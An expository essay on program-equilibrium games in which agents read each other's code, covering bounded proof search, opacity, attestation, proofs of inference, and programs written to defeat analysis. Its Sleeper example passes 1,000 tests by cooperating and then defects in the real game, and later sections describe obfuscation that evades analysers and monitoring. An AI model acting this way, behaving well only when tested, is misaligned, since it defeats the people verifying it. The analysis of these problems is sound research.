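A reader can avoid open-ended analysis by deciding in advance how much it will do. DUPOC, which defects unless it finds a proof of cooperation, does this with its proof budget k:

```
DUPOC_k(opponent's code):
    for every text of at most k symbols:
        if the text proves that the opponent returns C against DUPOC_k:
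            return C
    return D
```

DUPOC's counterpart, CUPOD, cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection. Duclaux and colleagues call the two programs DupocBot and CupodBot. Unlike FairBot, DUPOC always halts, because it searches only texts of k symbols or fewer, and there are finitely many of these.

When two copies of DUPOC meet, each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other will. Both cooperate if k is large enough. This is surprising because a proof seems to have to describe one copy finding a proof about the other copy finding a proof, and so on, which wouldn't fit in any budget. When Critch and colleagues asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what would happen, around 95% guessed that both searches would run out and both copies would defect.

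The reason is Critch's version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length. Let p(k) be a statement about a number k. Suppose the proof system can prove that, for every k, p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most k symbols. Then the system can prove p(k) for every k above some threshold. For DUPOC, p(k) is "two copies with budget k cooperate". If this statement has a proof of at most k symbols, both copies find it and cooperate, so the theorem applies.

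The proof uses a length g that is much smaller than k but much larger than the number of digits in k. In outline, it goes like this:

1. Write a sentence ψ that means "if ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, then the copies cooperate". Logicians have a standard technique for writing sentences that refer to themselves.
2. Suppose ψ has such a proof. The proof system can check it, and so can prove, using somewhat more symbols, that it exists. Combining this with ψ gives a proof that the copies cooperate. If k is large, the whole thing fits within k symbols, so both copies find it and cooperate.
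3. Step 2 shows that if ψ has a proof of at most g symbols, the copies cooperate. But that is what ψ means, so we have just proved ψ.
4. This proof of ψ is the same for every large k, except for the digits of k. When k is large enough, the proof is therefore shorter than g symbols. So ψ does have a proof of at most g symbols, and the copies cooperate.

Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs with different budgets. The extension requires each program to cooperate whenever it finds a proof that the other will, and to search longer when the other's code is longer. Critch and colleagues also give a version for agents that act randomly. Each agent cooperates with probability q if it can prove that the other cooperates with probability at least q. With large budgets, two such agents both cooperate with probability at least 2q − 1, which is 90% when q is 95%.

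The same theorem makes two copies of CUPOD defect, because a proof that they will defect also makes itself true. The size of the budget therefore reverses the outcome for both programs:

| | Budget too small for any proof | Large budget |
|---|---|---|
| **Two copies of DUPOC** | both defect, 0 each | both cooperate, 2 each |
| **Two copies of CUPOD** | both cooperate, 2 each | both defect, 0 each |

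More computing power doesn't always help agents that read each other's code. Two copies of CUPOD, an agent that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect, do better when neither has enough computing power to find such a proof.

Duclaux and colleagues prove that DUPOC's threshold exists but don't calculate it. The threshold depends on the computation needed in step 2, where the system checks one of its own proofs. Critch expected this amount to be proportional to the proof's length. Duclaux and colleagues prove only that, in their own proof system, it is at most a polynomial of degree 16 in that length. This bound is enough for the theorem because the proofs being checked are so much shorter than k, but it is little help in estimating practical budgets. If checking a proof as long as k written in binary took the 16th power of that length, the check would fit within k only once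 k passed about 10^32. The check may actually need far less computation.

### What the search costs

Critch and colleagues describe a search that tries every text in alphabetical order, using Python's 100 printable characters. With a budget of 10 symbols, there are about 10^20 texts, and checking a billion per second would take around 3,200 years. Even proving that DefectBot defects takes more than 10 symbols, and each extra symbol multiplies the time by 100. With a budget of a billion symbols, the number of texts is a 1 followed by two billion zeros.

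A proof search takes the most computation when it fails, because it has to try every candidate. DUPOC would check every candidate proof before defecting against DefectBot.

Nobody would search this way in practice. Critch and colleagues point out that their theorem doesn't depend on the order of the search. If two copies of DUPOC try the proof of their own cooperation first, they finish in a tiny fraction of a second. Choosing a proof to try first works only for opponents the designer has foreseen, but proof-search programs also have general techniques for guessing which steps are promising. Critch and colleagues conjecture that two copies of DUPOC using such techniques could cooperate on an ordinary home computer, but leave building them as an open problem.

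No one has proved that the search has to be slow. In a 1956 letter to von Neumann, Kurt Gödel asked how quickly a machine could determine whether a statement has a proof of length n. He thought that a method taking about n or n² steps would have enormous consequences, since it could replace much of a mathematician's work on yes-or-no questions. The problem is now known to be NP-complete, so a fast method for it would yield fast methods for every other problem in NP. Most researchers doubt that a fast method exists, but they can't rule it out. The astronomical numbers above come from a bad method, so a defender of this view shouldn't present them as what prediction requires.

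### An outcome that no budget changes

Because running these searches is impractical, Duclaux and colleagues work out the outcome of each match by proving theorems about the programs. They settle what DUPOC and CUPOD do against each other when they have the same budget. Critch and colleagues had conjectured that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, but couldn't prove it. The two programs look like mirror images, with C and D exchanged, which suggests an argument from symmetry. That argument was difficult to make because exchanging the letters in the programs doesn't exchange them inside the proof checker that both use.

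Duclaux and colleagues therefore chose a proof system that treats the two actions alike. It consists of Peano arithmetic, a symbol for each action, and an axiom stating that one symbol stands for 0 and the other for 1, without specifying which. If we exchange the two symbols throughout a proof, we get another valid proof of the same length. DUPOC looks for a proof that CUPOD cooperates, and CUPOD looks for a proof that DUPOC defects. Exchanging the symbols turns either proof into the other, so either both searches succeed or both fail.

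If both searches succeeded, CUPOD would defect even though DUPOC had found a proof that CUPOD would cooperate. That can't happen, because the system proves only true statements. So both searches fail and both programs take their default actions. DUPOC defects and gets 3, and CUPOD cooperates and gets −1.

CUPOD was looking for a proof that DUPOC defects, and DUPOC for a proof that CUPOD cooperates. Both statements are true, and neither is undecidable, since an observer with enough time could try every text of up to k symbols and confirm that both searches fail. But the result holds for every k, so the two programs would learn nothing more about each other even if both their budgets were a million times larger.

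### AntiBot and the cost of proving a failure

AntiBot, another program from Duclaux and colleagues, shows why a true statement of this kind can be out of reach. It plays against a copy of itself:

```
AntiBot_k(opponent's code):
    if some text of at most k symbols proves that
            AntiBot_k returns D against itself:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

If such a proof existed, AntiBot would return C, and the proved statement would be false. The system proves only true statements, so no such proof exists, and AntiBot returns D.

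Suppose we want to certify that AntiBot's search fails by proving that AntiBot takes its default action, D. A certificate of at most k symbols would be the proof that AntiBot looks for, which can't exist, so any certificate must be longer than k symbols. In general, proving that a search has failed can require a longer proof than any the search checked.

The argument that AntiBot returns D was short because we assumed that the proof system proves only true statements. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, the system can't prove this about itself. It can prove limited versions, such as that no proof of at most 1,000 symbols ends in a contradiction, because that only requires checking finitely many texts. The question is how long the proofs of these limited versions have to be.

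### A match that depends on an open problem

The answer matters when DUPOC plays CupodTrollBot, a program that cooperates with every program except CUPOD. CupodTrollBot searches for a proof of at most k symbols that its opponent's text is identical to CUPOD's, defects if it finds one, and cooperates otherwise. DUPOC's text is different, so the search fails for every k and CupodTrollBot cooperates.

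DUPOC has to prove this within its own budget of k symbols. CupodTrollBot cooperates only because a search with budget k has failed, so DUPOC needs a proof that the search failed, and the AntiBot example shows that such a proof doesn't always fit within the budget. If it fits here, both programs cooperate and get 2 each. If it doesn't, DUPOC defects while CupodTrollBot cooperates, and they get 3 and −1 respectively.

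Duclaux and colleagues couldn't determine which of these happens. They prove that if the certificate fits, the proof system can also prove, in about k symbols, that it has no contradiction of about k symbols. As far as they know, whether it can do this is an open question, which they call the *bounded consistency problem*. Harvey Friedman and Pavel Pudlák showed decades ago that any proof that the system has no contradiction of up to n symbols must have at least n^ε symbols, for some ε greater than zero. If ε is small, this bound is far below n, so it doesn't settle the match.

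Duclaux and colleagues studied twelve programs, each only a few lines long, in all 78 possible pairings, including each program against itself. They determined the outcome of 69 pairings and showed that the other 9 depend on questions like this one.

PrudentBot has the same problem. Critch and colleagues had asked whether a version with a proof budget exists, and Duclaux and colleagues built one. PrudentBot's second test requires a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. If the opponent also searches for proofs, this means proving that its search fails. In the original PrudentBot, that proof can use the assumption that Peano arithmetic is consistent, but in the version with a budget, the proof has to fit into k symbols. Two copies cooperate if such proofs fit and defect against each other otherwise.

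The match with CupodTrollBot is hard partly because of how CupodTrollBot is written. It could have compared the two texts character by character, as CliqueBot does, and still behaved the same way. DUPOC would then have needed only a proof that two texts differ, which is short compared with a large budget.

### Proofs written by language models

Duclaux and colleagues wrote their theory in Lean, a language for mathematical proofs. A small program called the kernel checks every step of a Lean proof, so readers don't have to trust the proof's author. The researchers designed the definitions, theorem statements and overall structure, but AI agents based on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the code. The project took around two months and produced about 159,000 lines of code, with about 11,000 theorems and lemmas.

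About 96,000 of those lines prove the degree-16 bound on the computation the system needs to check its own proofs. Earlier work had assumed a bound of this kind. Another 20,000 lines prove the outcomes of the matches.

The proof that the seL4 kernel is correct has a similar number of lines, about 200,000, and took around 20 person-years. The comparison is rough because the two projects used different proof languages and lines of proof vary greatly in difficulty. Two months is also calendar time, so we can't infer from it how much human work or computing the project needed. Even so, very few people would have attempted a proof of this size on such a specialised topic by hand.

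Machine checking is useful here because people's intuitions about these programs are poor. Critch and colleagues described an agent called DIMCID, which defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects". They posed its match against CooperateBot as an easy exercise and gave mutual cooperation as the answer. Duclaux and colleagues prove that, with a large budget, DIMCID defects against everyone. If DIMCID defects, then "if I cooperate, my opponent defects" is true because DIMCID doesn't cooperate. A proof that DIMCID will defect therefore makes it defect, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

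The kernel can't check whether the definitions describe the right game. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the risk of a wrong definition by basing everything on ten definitions and an existing library of logic, so a sceptical reader has far fewer than 159,000 lines to inspect.

### What cheaper proofs would change

A reader could use a language model in the same way. The model would suggest proofs about the opponent, and a checker would reject the invalid ones. A poor model would make the reader answer "unknown" more often, but couldn't make it accept an invalid proof. As models improve, the reader could find longer proofs with the same amount of computation.

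An agent could also prepare proofs in advance. Most of the theorems by Duclaux and colleagues cover every budget, or every sufficiently large one, so nobody has to prove them again for each match. Agents could share a library of proofs about common programs and look up their opponents in it. They would still need a new proof for an unfamiliar opponent, perhaps within minutes, and that opponent might be far more complicated than the programs in this study.

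Better models can't find proofs that don't exist. Even an agent that could instantly try every text of k symbols would find no proof of what AntiBot does, and DUPOC would still defect against CUPOD. Such an agent could use a larger budget, which would help if its opponent's budget stayed the same. But if the opponent's budget grew too, proofs about its failed searches could also get longer.

### Has undecidability disappeared?

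A defender of the undecidability view can fairly say that attributing the limit to computing resources doesn't remove the obstacle, because the old theorems come back in another form. Under a deadline, ContraryBot's trick gives the time hierarchy theorem. AntiBot is a version of Gödel's unprovable sentence with a limit on the length of proofs.

The change still matters, because a reader can overcome a limit on computing power by having more resources than its opponent. No amount of computing power lets a reader solve the halting problem, but a reader with far more time than AntiBot can check every text that AntiBot searches and learn that AntiBot returns D. Two equally powerful agents don't have this option. The match between DUPOC and CUPOD shows that, for such agents, some of these limits are as final as undecidability.

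But these are special cases, in which a program's behaviour depends on the failure of a search or on the output of the analyser trying to predict it. An opponent that simply decides whether to cooperate, such as the five-line program with the loop, doesn't cause this problem. The computing needed to analyse it depends mainly on how its author wrote it and how good the available tools are.

DUPOC gives programmers a reason to write programs that take less computation to analyse. Critch and colleagues note that it cooperates only with opponents whose cooperation is *legible*, meaning that they are written so that others can establish their behaviour with a manageable amount of computation. If a program would have cooperated but its code is too tangled for DUPOC to analyse within its budget, DUPOC defects against it, just as it does against DefectBot.

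## The view that the limit is opacity

DUPOC rewards opponents for being easy to analyse, but it needs their code. Many companies sell access to AI models and keep the weights secret, so another company's agent can send such a model messages and read its replies but can't inspect it. Two agents might each know only which company built the other. On this view, opacity limits real agents first, because decidability and proof length matter only once an agent has something to analyse.

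An agent can be opaque because its code is hidden, or because nobody understands its weights even though they are public. Hidden code is the simpler case, and game theorists have worked out some of its consequences.

### Beliefs in place of code

Duclaux and colleagues model hidden code with what they call *partial transparency*. Both players choose their programs from a finite list that everybody knows. Each program receives a *belief* instead of its opponent's code. The belief gives each program on the list a probability of being the opponent. A rule called a transparency map determines which belief a program receives for each possible opponent.

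If the map always puts all probability on the program the opponent submitted, this is the ordinary program game. If the map produces the same belief whatever the opponent submits, the reader learns nothing, and choosing a program amounts to choosing C or D in the original game. Most real situations lie between these two cases. For example, a reader might be able to query its opponent as a black box, or might know which family of models the opponent belongs to.

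### Changes that the other player can't see

Suppose a reader can run its opponent on 1,000 test inputs but can't see its code. The opponent's owner can choose between these programs:

```
Steady(input):
    return C

Sleeper(input):
    if input is one of the 1,000 test inputs:
        return C
    else:
        return D
```

Steady and Sleeper both return C on every test, so the reader has the same belief about both. Suppose also that the input in the real game isn't one of the tests. If the reader cooperates when its opponent submits Steady, it also cooperates when the opponent submits Sleeper. Sleeper then earns its owner 3, while Steady earns 2. A cooperating reader and Steady are therefore not in equilibrium, however the reader interprets its test results. Adding more tests doesn't change this as long as Sleeper can still distinguish the real input from the tests.

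Duclaux and colleagues turn this into a theorem. A player has *undetectable deviations* if, for any program the player might submit, any belief that program might receive, and any action, the player could replace the program with one that looks the same to the other player and takes that action on that belief. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure program equilibria, in which neither player picks a program at random, have exactly the same outcomes as the original game's pure Nash equilibria.

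The proof starts with two programs in equilibrium. Each player has some action that is a best reply to what the other player does. By assumption, the player can switch to a program that takes this action and looks the same as before. The other program then receives the same belief and acts as it did before, so the switch earns the player the most it could get against the other program's action. Since no switch is profitable in equilibrium, the player must have been earning that much already. This is true of both players, so their actions form a Nash equilibrium of the original game. Conversely, if two actions form a Nash equilibrium, the players can submit programs that always take those actions. Neither player can gain by switching, because a switch doesn't change what the other program does.

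In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the only outcome left is mutual defection, even if only one player can deviate undetectably. By the argument above, that player defects in every pure equilibrium. The other player would get −1 by cooperating and can get 0 by submitting DefectBot, so they defect too, even if their own code is readable to everyone.

The theorem depends on what the reader's information is about, not on how much of it there is. Two CliqueBots can cooperate in equilibrium when each learns only one bit, whether its opponent is CliqueBot. A reader that sees 9,999 of an opponent's 10,000 lines may have no useful information if the hidden line can override the rest. Duclaux and colleagues compare this to the economist Bengt Holmström's 1979 result that an extra signal can improve an employment contract only if it adds information about what the employee did.

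The theorem is about a single game. If the players expect to meet again, the reader can see Sleeper's defection after the first game and defect in later ones. A contract with penalties would also change the payoffs. So opacity doesn't rule out cooperation between companies that deal with each other for years, but their cooperation would depend mainly on reputation or the courts rather than on reading code.

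### How much information eight programs need

Duclaux and colleagues ran an experiment to find out what happens under partial transparency. They used the usual payoffs and eight short programs: CooperateBot, DefectBot, DUPOC, CUPOD, TitForTatBot and three others.

Programs like DUPOC take an opponent's code as input, so they first had to be adapted to work with beliefs about who the opponent is. The adapted program adds up the probabilities of all the opponents it would cooperate with if it knew who they were. It cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, the *caution* parameter. This makes DUPOC exploitable, which it wasn't before. At caution 0.8, it can cooperate even when it assigns a 20% probability to its opponent being DefectBot.

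The beliefs came from one of two kinds of signal, each based on a distance between programs. The behavioural distance is how many of the eight opponents two programs treat differently. For instance, DUPOC is 2 from TitForTatBot and 5 from CooperateBot. The syntactic distance is the number of edits that turn one program's syntax tree into the other's, divided by the size of the larger tree. When the opponent submits program A, the reader assigns each program B a probability proportional to e^(−d/T), where d is the distance from A to B. A higher T blurs the signal more. As T approaches 0, the belief settles on A, and as T grows, it approaches equal probabilities for all eight programs.

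With T = 1 and behavioural distances, a reader facing DUPOC assigns a 67% probability to its opponent being DUPOC. TitForTatBot, CUPOD and a program called OBot get about 9% each, DefectBot gets 3%, and the other three share the remaining 2%. If the reader is also DUPOC, it would cooperate with DUPOC, TitForTatBot and CooperateBot, whose probabilities add up to 77%. It therefore cooperates at caution 0.7 and defects at caution 0.8.

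The *transparency level* puts the two kinds of signal on a common scale. If all eight programs are equally likely, identifying one takes 3 bits of information, and the transparency level is the share of those bits that the signal supplies on average. It is 0 if the signal is useless and 1 if it always identifies the opponent. The researchers calculated all the equilibria for each of 101 transparency levels and 9 levels of caution. They also simulated populations in which programs meet at random and become more common if they earn more than average.

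Cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. At caution 0.8 with behavioural signals, every equilibrium at transparency 0.47 was mutual defection, but at 0.48 a fully cooperative equilibrium existed and every simulated population reached it. Below such thresholds, populations ended in mutual defection, except in three narrow ranges of low transparency where they cycled without settling. More cautious programs needed more transparency. At caution 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for behavioural signals and 0.07 for syntactic ones, or about 0.4 and 0.2 of a bit. At caution 1, both kinds of signal had to be fully transparent, because a program at that level requires certainty and the formula for beliefs gives DefectBot some probability whenever T is above 0.

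Cooperation needs only a fifth of a bit here because no two of the eight programs look alike, so the theorem about undetectable deviations doesn't apply. A ninth program could act as DUPOC does when it knows who its opponent is, but defect when it is unsure. Its behavioural signal would be identical to DUPOC's. A player could then switch from DUPOC to this program unnoticed and get 3 instead of 2, so two copies of DUPOC could no longer cooperate in equilibrium at any level below full transparency. Somebody who wanted to exploit DUPOC would write such a program, so the low thresholds are weak evidence against the opacity view when opponents can write whatever they like.

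DUPOC's matches against two of the other programs also depend on the open question about proof lengths that left its match with CupodTrollBot unsettled. For the experiment, Duclaux and colleagues assumed that DUPOC finds no proof in these matches. Under the opposite assumption, full cooperation still appears at high transparency, but there is no longer a single threshold. They expect transparency to increase cooperation between large language models too, but they haven't tested this, and they acknowledge a wide gap between their toy programs and large neural networks.

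### When one number is enough

A stray space is enough to stop CliqueBot cooperating, and a natural repair is to measure how different the two programs are. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022), Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues study games in which each program receives only this measure of difference. The policy (C, θ, D) cooperates if the difference is at most θ and defects otherwise. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it is rational to cooperate more with similar opponents. This matches the intuition that (C, θ, D) is a sensible policy and that (D, θ, C), which does the reverse, is not.

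Two players who both submit (C, θ, D) see a small difference and cooperate. If one switches to DefectBot, the difference should rise above θ, and then the other defects. This can sustain cooperation even if the measurement is quite poor. If the measurement exposes DefectBot with probability q, switching earns 3(1 − q) on average, compared with 2 for staying, so switching gains nothing if q is at least one third. If the measurement also gives a false alarm 10% of the time when two copies meet, staying earns 1.8 and q has to be at least 0.4.

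The number has to reflect differences in how the programs behave, though. If it counted only edits to the text, a player could change a single C to D in a long cooperative program and the number would stay well below θ, so the deviation would again be undetectable.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) uses similarity differently. It gives each pair of agents a number b between 0 and 1, which is the probability one agent assigns to the other making the same change of strategy. When b = 0, the equilibria are the ordinary Nash ones. When b = 1, the agents are exact copies and must play the best strategy they could both adopt. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that leaves mutual cooperation gets 0 if the other follows and 3 if it doesn't, for an expected payoff of 3(1 − b). Mutual cooperation is therefore stable when b is at least one third. Mutual defection is unstable when b is above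 one third.

In this second model, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what a similar agent will choose. Neither agent reads any code, and the other agent doesn't react to anything. Decision theorists disagree about whether it is rational to treat a choice as evidence in this way when it has no effect on the other agent. Someone who thinks it isn't would defect even against an exact copy.

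### Whether the code shown is the code that runs

Unlike undecidability, opacity is partly a choice, and a cooperator has a reason to show its code. But an opponent could show DUPOC's code while running DefectBot. Program games exclude this possibility by giving each program its opponent's actual code. Outside the game, someone has to verify that the code shown is the code being run, and there are two main methods for doing so.

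The first relies on hardware. The hardware isolates part of a computer, called a *trusted execution environment*, and encrypts its memory so that even the host's operating system can't read or alter what runs there. When software starts in this environment, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and signs the fingerprint with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how this process, called *attestation*, now covers GPUs as well as CPUs and lets a remote party verify what is running before trusting it.

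Attestation adds little overhead. *EnclaveX* (2026) measured about 1.2 seconds for a complete attestation of a machine with an H200, a GPU used for large models. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports that the encryption slows inference by less than 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and by almost nothing for one with 70 billion. *OTRO* (2026) reports that Meta, Microsoft and Google are building commercial services on this technology.

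Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that attestation only moves trust to the chip vendor, whose keys and firmware must be sound and whose chips must not leak secrets through side effects such as timing. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* adds that vendors have given up some resistance to physical attack to keep the overhead low. This is a problem for the reader when the opponent's owner has physical access to the machine. Renting the machine from a cloud company would help, but the reader would then have to trust that company too.

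A fingerprint also covers only the software the machine loaded at launch. If an agent later downloads new weights or takes instructions from its owner, the fingerprint stays the same unless the measured software checks for these changes. The reader can interpret a fingerprint only if it has a copy of the program to match it against or trusts somebody who does.

### Proofs of inference

The second method needs no special hardware. The provider of a model publishes a *commitment*, a short fingerprint of the weights that the provider can't change later without detection. With each reply, the provider supplies a cryptographic proof that the committed weights produce that reply from the given prompt. The verifier can check this proof without having the weights. The proof system turns the calculation into a large set of equations and tests random combinations of them, which a false claim would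 almost certainly fail.

Until recently the cost was prohibitive. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for a model with 7 billion parameters, and in February 2026 Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, still called such proofs infeasible for large models. That changed in November 2026. Anthropic and its collaborators released FlashProve, whose costs appear in Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). In the same month, Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, described another system. Both sets of figures are the developers' own:

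| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| **Model** | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters, about 17 billion active per token | Qwen2.5-32B, 32 billion parameters |
| **Length proved** | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
| **Proving time on one GPU** | about 9 seconds | 92.5 seconds |
| **Cost relative to inference** | 72 to 94 times | 41 to 50 times |
| **Size of proof** | 19 MB | 141 MB |
| **Time to check on one CPU core** | about 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
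| **Hides the weights** | yes | no |

FlashProve's 9 seconds is an average, since it proves requests in batches. The relative overheads aren't directly comparable, because FlashProve's baseline is a fast commercial-style server and Sable's is its own slower version of the model. Proving has still become much faster. An earlier system took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same Llama model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). Solberg puts the price of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents. Few providers would pay that for every chat message, but it is negligible for an agent about to sign a contract.

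The proofs cover a slightly different model from the one most providers run. Ordinary inference uses floating-point arithmetic, whose results can change slightly with the hardware and with how the server groups requests. A proof requires one exact answer, so both systems replace the model with a version that uses only integers. In Sable, this version's top choice for the next token differs from the ordinary model's at 13.7% of positions. Solberg reports that FlashProve's differs at 7% to 9% of positions, and that each FlashProve proof checks only one token by default. A proof applies to an agent's decisions only if the agent makes them with the integer version.

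Song proposes to keep the ordinary floating-point model and prove only a random sample of its calculations, allowing for rounding. With the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation, or replace just under half of the tokens, and still pass. That may be enough to catch a company that secretly serves a cheaper model, but it isn't enough for a program game. An agent might reason for thousands of tokens and then write "cooperate" or "defect", and its owner could change that last word without coming near the limit. Song says the scheme doesn't aim to catch such small changes. Lowering the limit from 50% to 10% would make a proof take about 6.6 times as much computation and would still miss one altered word.

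*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) presents a check that takes milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for an older full proof on a model with 7 billion parameters. However, the new check relies on an assumption supported by experiments where the full proof relies on cryptography.

A full proof could sometimes make reading the opponent unnecessary. Suppose an opponent proves that its committed model returns C when given the reader's program, and a referee carries out whatever the model returns. The reader then knows what the opponent will do without seeing any of its weights. The method fails if each player waits for the other's proof before deciding, since neither would ever start.

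Attestation and proofs of inference can identify a program without showing what it will do next. They would expose a player who passes the 1,000 tests with Steady and then runs Sleeper in the real game, because the two programs have different fingerprints. But a player could submit Sleeper from the start without being detected, because its fingerprint stays the same when it switches from cooperating in the tests to defecting afterwards.

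## Whether opponents are typical programs or chosen to defeat analysis

Sleeper, which cooperates in the tests and then defects, is unlikely to arise by accident. Defenders of the undecidability view assume an adversary who picks the worst possible program for the agent reading it. People who build program analysers judge them mostly on ordinary software, which wasn't written to defeat analysis. Much of the disagreement between the two groups is about where opponents come from.

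Mathematicians define a typical program differently, as one drawn at random from all programs of a given size. They calculate the share of programs up to some size that have a property, then let the size grow. *Universality and Almost Decidability* (2015) calls a set *generic* if its share tends to 100% and *negligible* if its share tends to 0. A problem is *almost decidable* if some algorithm can recognise a generic set of inputs and solve the problem for all of them. Even an undecidable problem might be almost decidable, with the algorithm failing only on a negligible set of inputs.

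### Random programs that fall off the tape

*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2006) proves that an algorithm can decide the halting problem for almost all programs on one common type of Turing machine. The machine has a head that moves along a row of cells, each containing 0 or 1. The row has a left end, where the head starts, but no right end. A program is a table with an entry for each combination of the machine's n states and the symbols the head might read. The entry gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state, which may be "halt". If the head tries to move left from the first cell, it falls off and the computation stops, but this does not count as halting.

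Suppose we fill in the table at random. If n is large, the machine's early steps almost always lead to states it hasn't been in before. The entry for a new state has had no influence on the run so far, so it is equally likely to send the head left or right. The head therefore moves like a random walk, and George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually reaches any given cell with probability 1. So for nearly all programs, the head falls off the left end before the machine halts or repeats a state. An algorithm can check this by running the program for n steps.

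Half of these programs fall off on their first step. About 92% of random walks fall off within 100 steps, and a machine with a million states has less than a 0.5% chance of repeating a state in that time.

This theorem is correct, but nobody would submit the programs it describes to a game. An opponent drawn this way would have a 50% chance of crashing after reading one symbol of the reader's code. The proof also needs the tape to have an end. The head can't fall off a tape that is infinite in both directions, and the easy programs Hamkins and Miasnikov identify there are those whose tables never mention "halt", about 13.5% of the total. They left open whether some algorithm could handle nearly all programs on such a tape, and the question was still open when Bienvenu, Desfontaines and Shen returned to it in *Generic algorithms for halting problem and optimal machines revisited* (2015).

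### Results that depend on the programming language

In 1974 Nancy Lynch showed that the share of hard programs can be almost anything, depending on how programs are numbered. Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, illustrates this with an invented language called SpaciousC++. If the first half of a program's text consists of spaces, the program runs as ordinary C++. Otherwise it halts immediately. Any C++ program can be written in SpaciousC++, but almost all SpaciousC++ programs halt immediately, so a checker that only counts spaces is right about nearly all of them, an effect Valmari calls "an anomaly stealing the result".

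Real languages have similar anomalies. Most strings of characters aren't valid C++, so if strings that don't compile count as programs, the typical program does nothing. *Computing A Glimpse of Randomness* reports testing whether each program of up to 84 bits halts on a particular register machine, but Köhler, Schindelhauer and Ziegler (2005), in *On Approximating Real-World Halting Problems*, point out that the overwhelming majority of programs for that machine contain no halt instruction.

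Köhler and colleagues wanted a result about a language that people use, so they chose BF, an eight-character language that people program in for fun, and counted only valid programs. BF is *dense*, meaning that for every program, the programs that compute the same thing make up at least some fixed positive share of all programs at every sufficiently large size. In a dense language, every algorithm for the halting problem fails on at least some fixed positive share of inputs, however large they get, though the share may depend on the algorithm. Köhler and colleagues strengthened this by proving that one positive share works for all algorithms, but only at infinitely many sizes and perhaps not every size. Lynch had proved a similar result under a stricter condition on the language. Bienvenu and colleagues give simpler proofs for languages into which any other language's programs can be translated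 with a fixed number of extra bits, and show that an algorithm that flips coins does no better.

This seems to contradict the result about Turing machines and support the undecidability view, but it matters which programs the algorithms fail on. Valmari's version of the proof begins with a program that runs the algorithm on its input and does the opposite, as ContraryBot does. In a dense language, a fixed share of all programs behave exactly like this one, and the algorithm fails on each of them when the program's input is its own code. In BF, one can make such copies by adding a loop that never runs to the start of the program and filling it with junk.

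That share can be tiny. For a program of m characters, the construction by Köhler and colleagues guarantees a share of 1 in 8^(m+2). The contrary program has to contain the algorithm it contradicts, so even a small one might be 1,000 characters long, which makes the guaranteed share about 1 in 10^905. The real share of hard programs could be much larger, but this proof doesn't show that. Valmari couldn't determine whether C++ meets a condition of this kind.

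None of these theorems settles what kind of programs a reader will encounter, because people don't write programs by choosing characters at random. SV-COMP's figures are much better evidence about ordinary software.

### Satisfiability as a parallel

There has been a similar argument about the satisfiability problem (SAT), with which people have far more practical experience. SAT is the problem of deciding whether the variables of a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the whole formula is true. Bounded model checkers usually produce formulas of this kind. SAT is NP-complete, so it is thought to be hard in the worst case.

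Engineers use SAT solvers every day on formulas from chip design and software checking, some with more than a million variables. These formulas have a lot of structure, which the solvers exploit. Köhler and colleagues draw on this sort of experience with NP-complete problems when they suggest treating halting the same way. They argue that even a checker that was wrong about one program in ten could have kept many buggy versions of a certain operating system from being released too early.

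Random SAT formulas with three variables per clause are hardest to solve when they have about 4.3 clauses per variable, the ratio at which roughly half of them have a solution. A random formula at that ratio with several hundred variables can take a solver longer than an industrial formula with a million. Random sampling is therefore a poor guide to what people write, since random Turing machines are far easier to analyse than useful programs, while random SAT formulas can be far harder than useful ones.

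Other formulas are designed to be hard. One family states that n + 1 pigeons fit into n holes with no two sharing. This is obviously false, but Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of any refutation by *resolution*, the style of reasoning behind most solvers, grows exponentially with n. A solver that can count refutes the same formula easily, so the difficulty depends on the solver as well as the formula. Likewise, Valmari notes that no single program defeats every halting checker.

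Someone writing a program to defeat analysis gains a great deal from knowing which tool the analyst uses. They can also choose a problem that defeats every known tool. Cryptography depends on being able to generate such problems on demand with little computation.

### Code written to resist analysis

Malware writers have designed programs to defeat analysis for decades, because antivirus software checks programs before letting them run. The simplest method is to compress or encrypt the harmful part and unpack it only when the program runs. A static analyser, which examines code without running it, can then examine little more than the unpacking routine. Another method is to add branches that never execute, controlled by conditions whose outcome the writer knows but an analyser cannot easily determine.

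In 2007, Andreas Moser, Christopher Kruegel and Engin Kirda hid the constants in programs behind calculations, some of them based on hard SAT formulas. They used the hidden constants to obscure which instruction ran next and where the program stored its data. The resulting programs evaded an advanced detector that looked for harmful behaviour instead of familiar strings of bytes. The researchers concluded that static analysis alone might no longer be enough to identify malware. Analysts also run suspicious programs in isolation, but malware authors have responded with code that checks for signs of monitoring.

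An opponent could use a similar trick. Suppose its owner can send it one message after the reader has finished its analysis:

```
TangledBot(reader's code):
    v = 600 true-or-false values from the owner's message
    if v makes formula F true:
        return D
    else:
        return C
```

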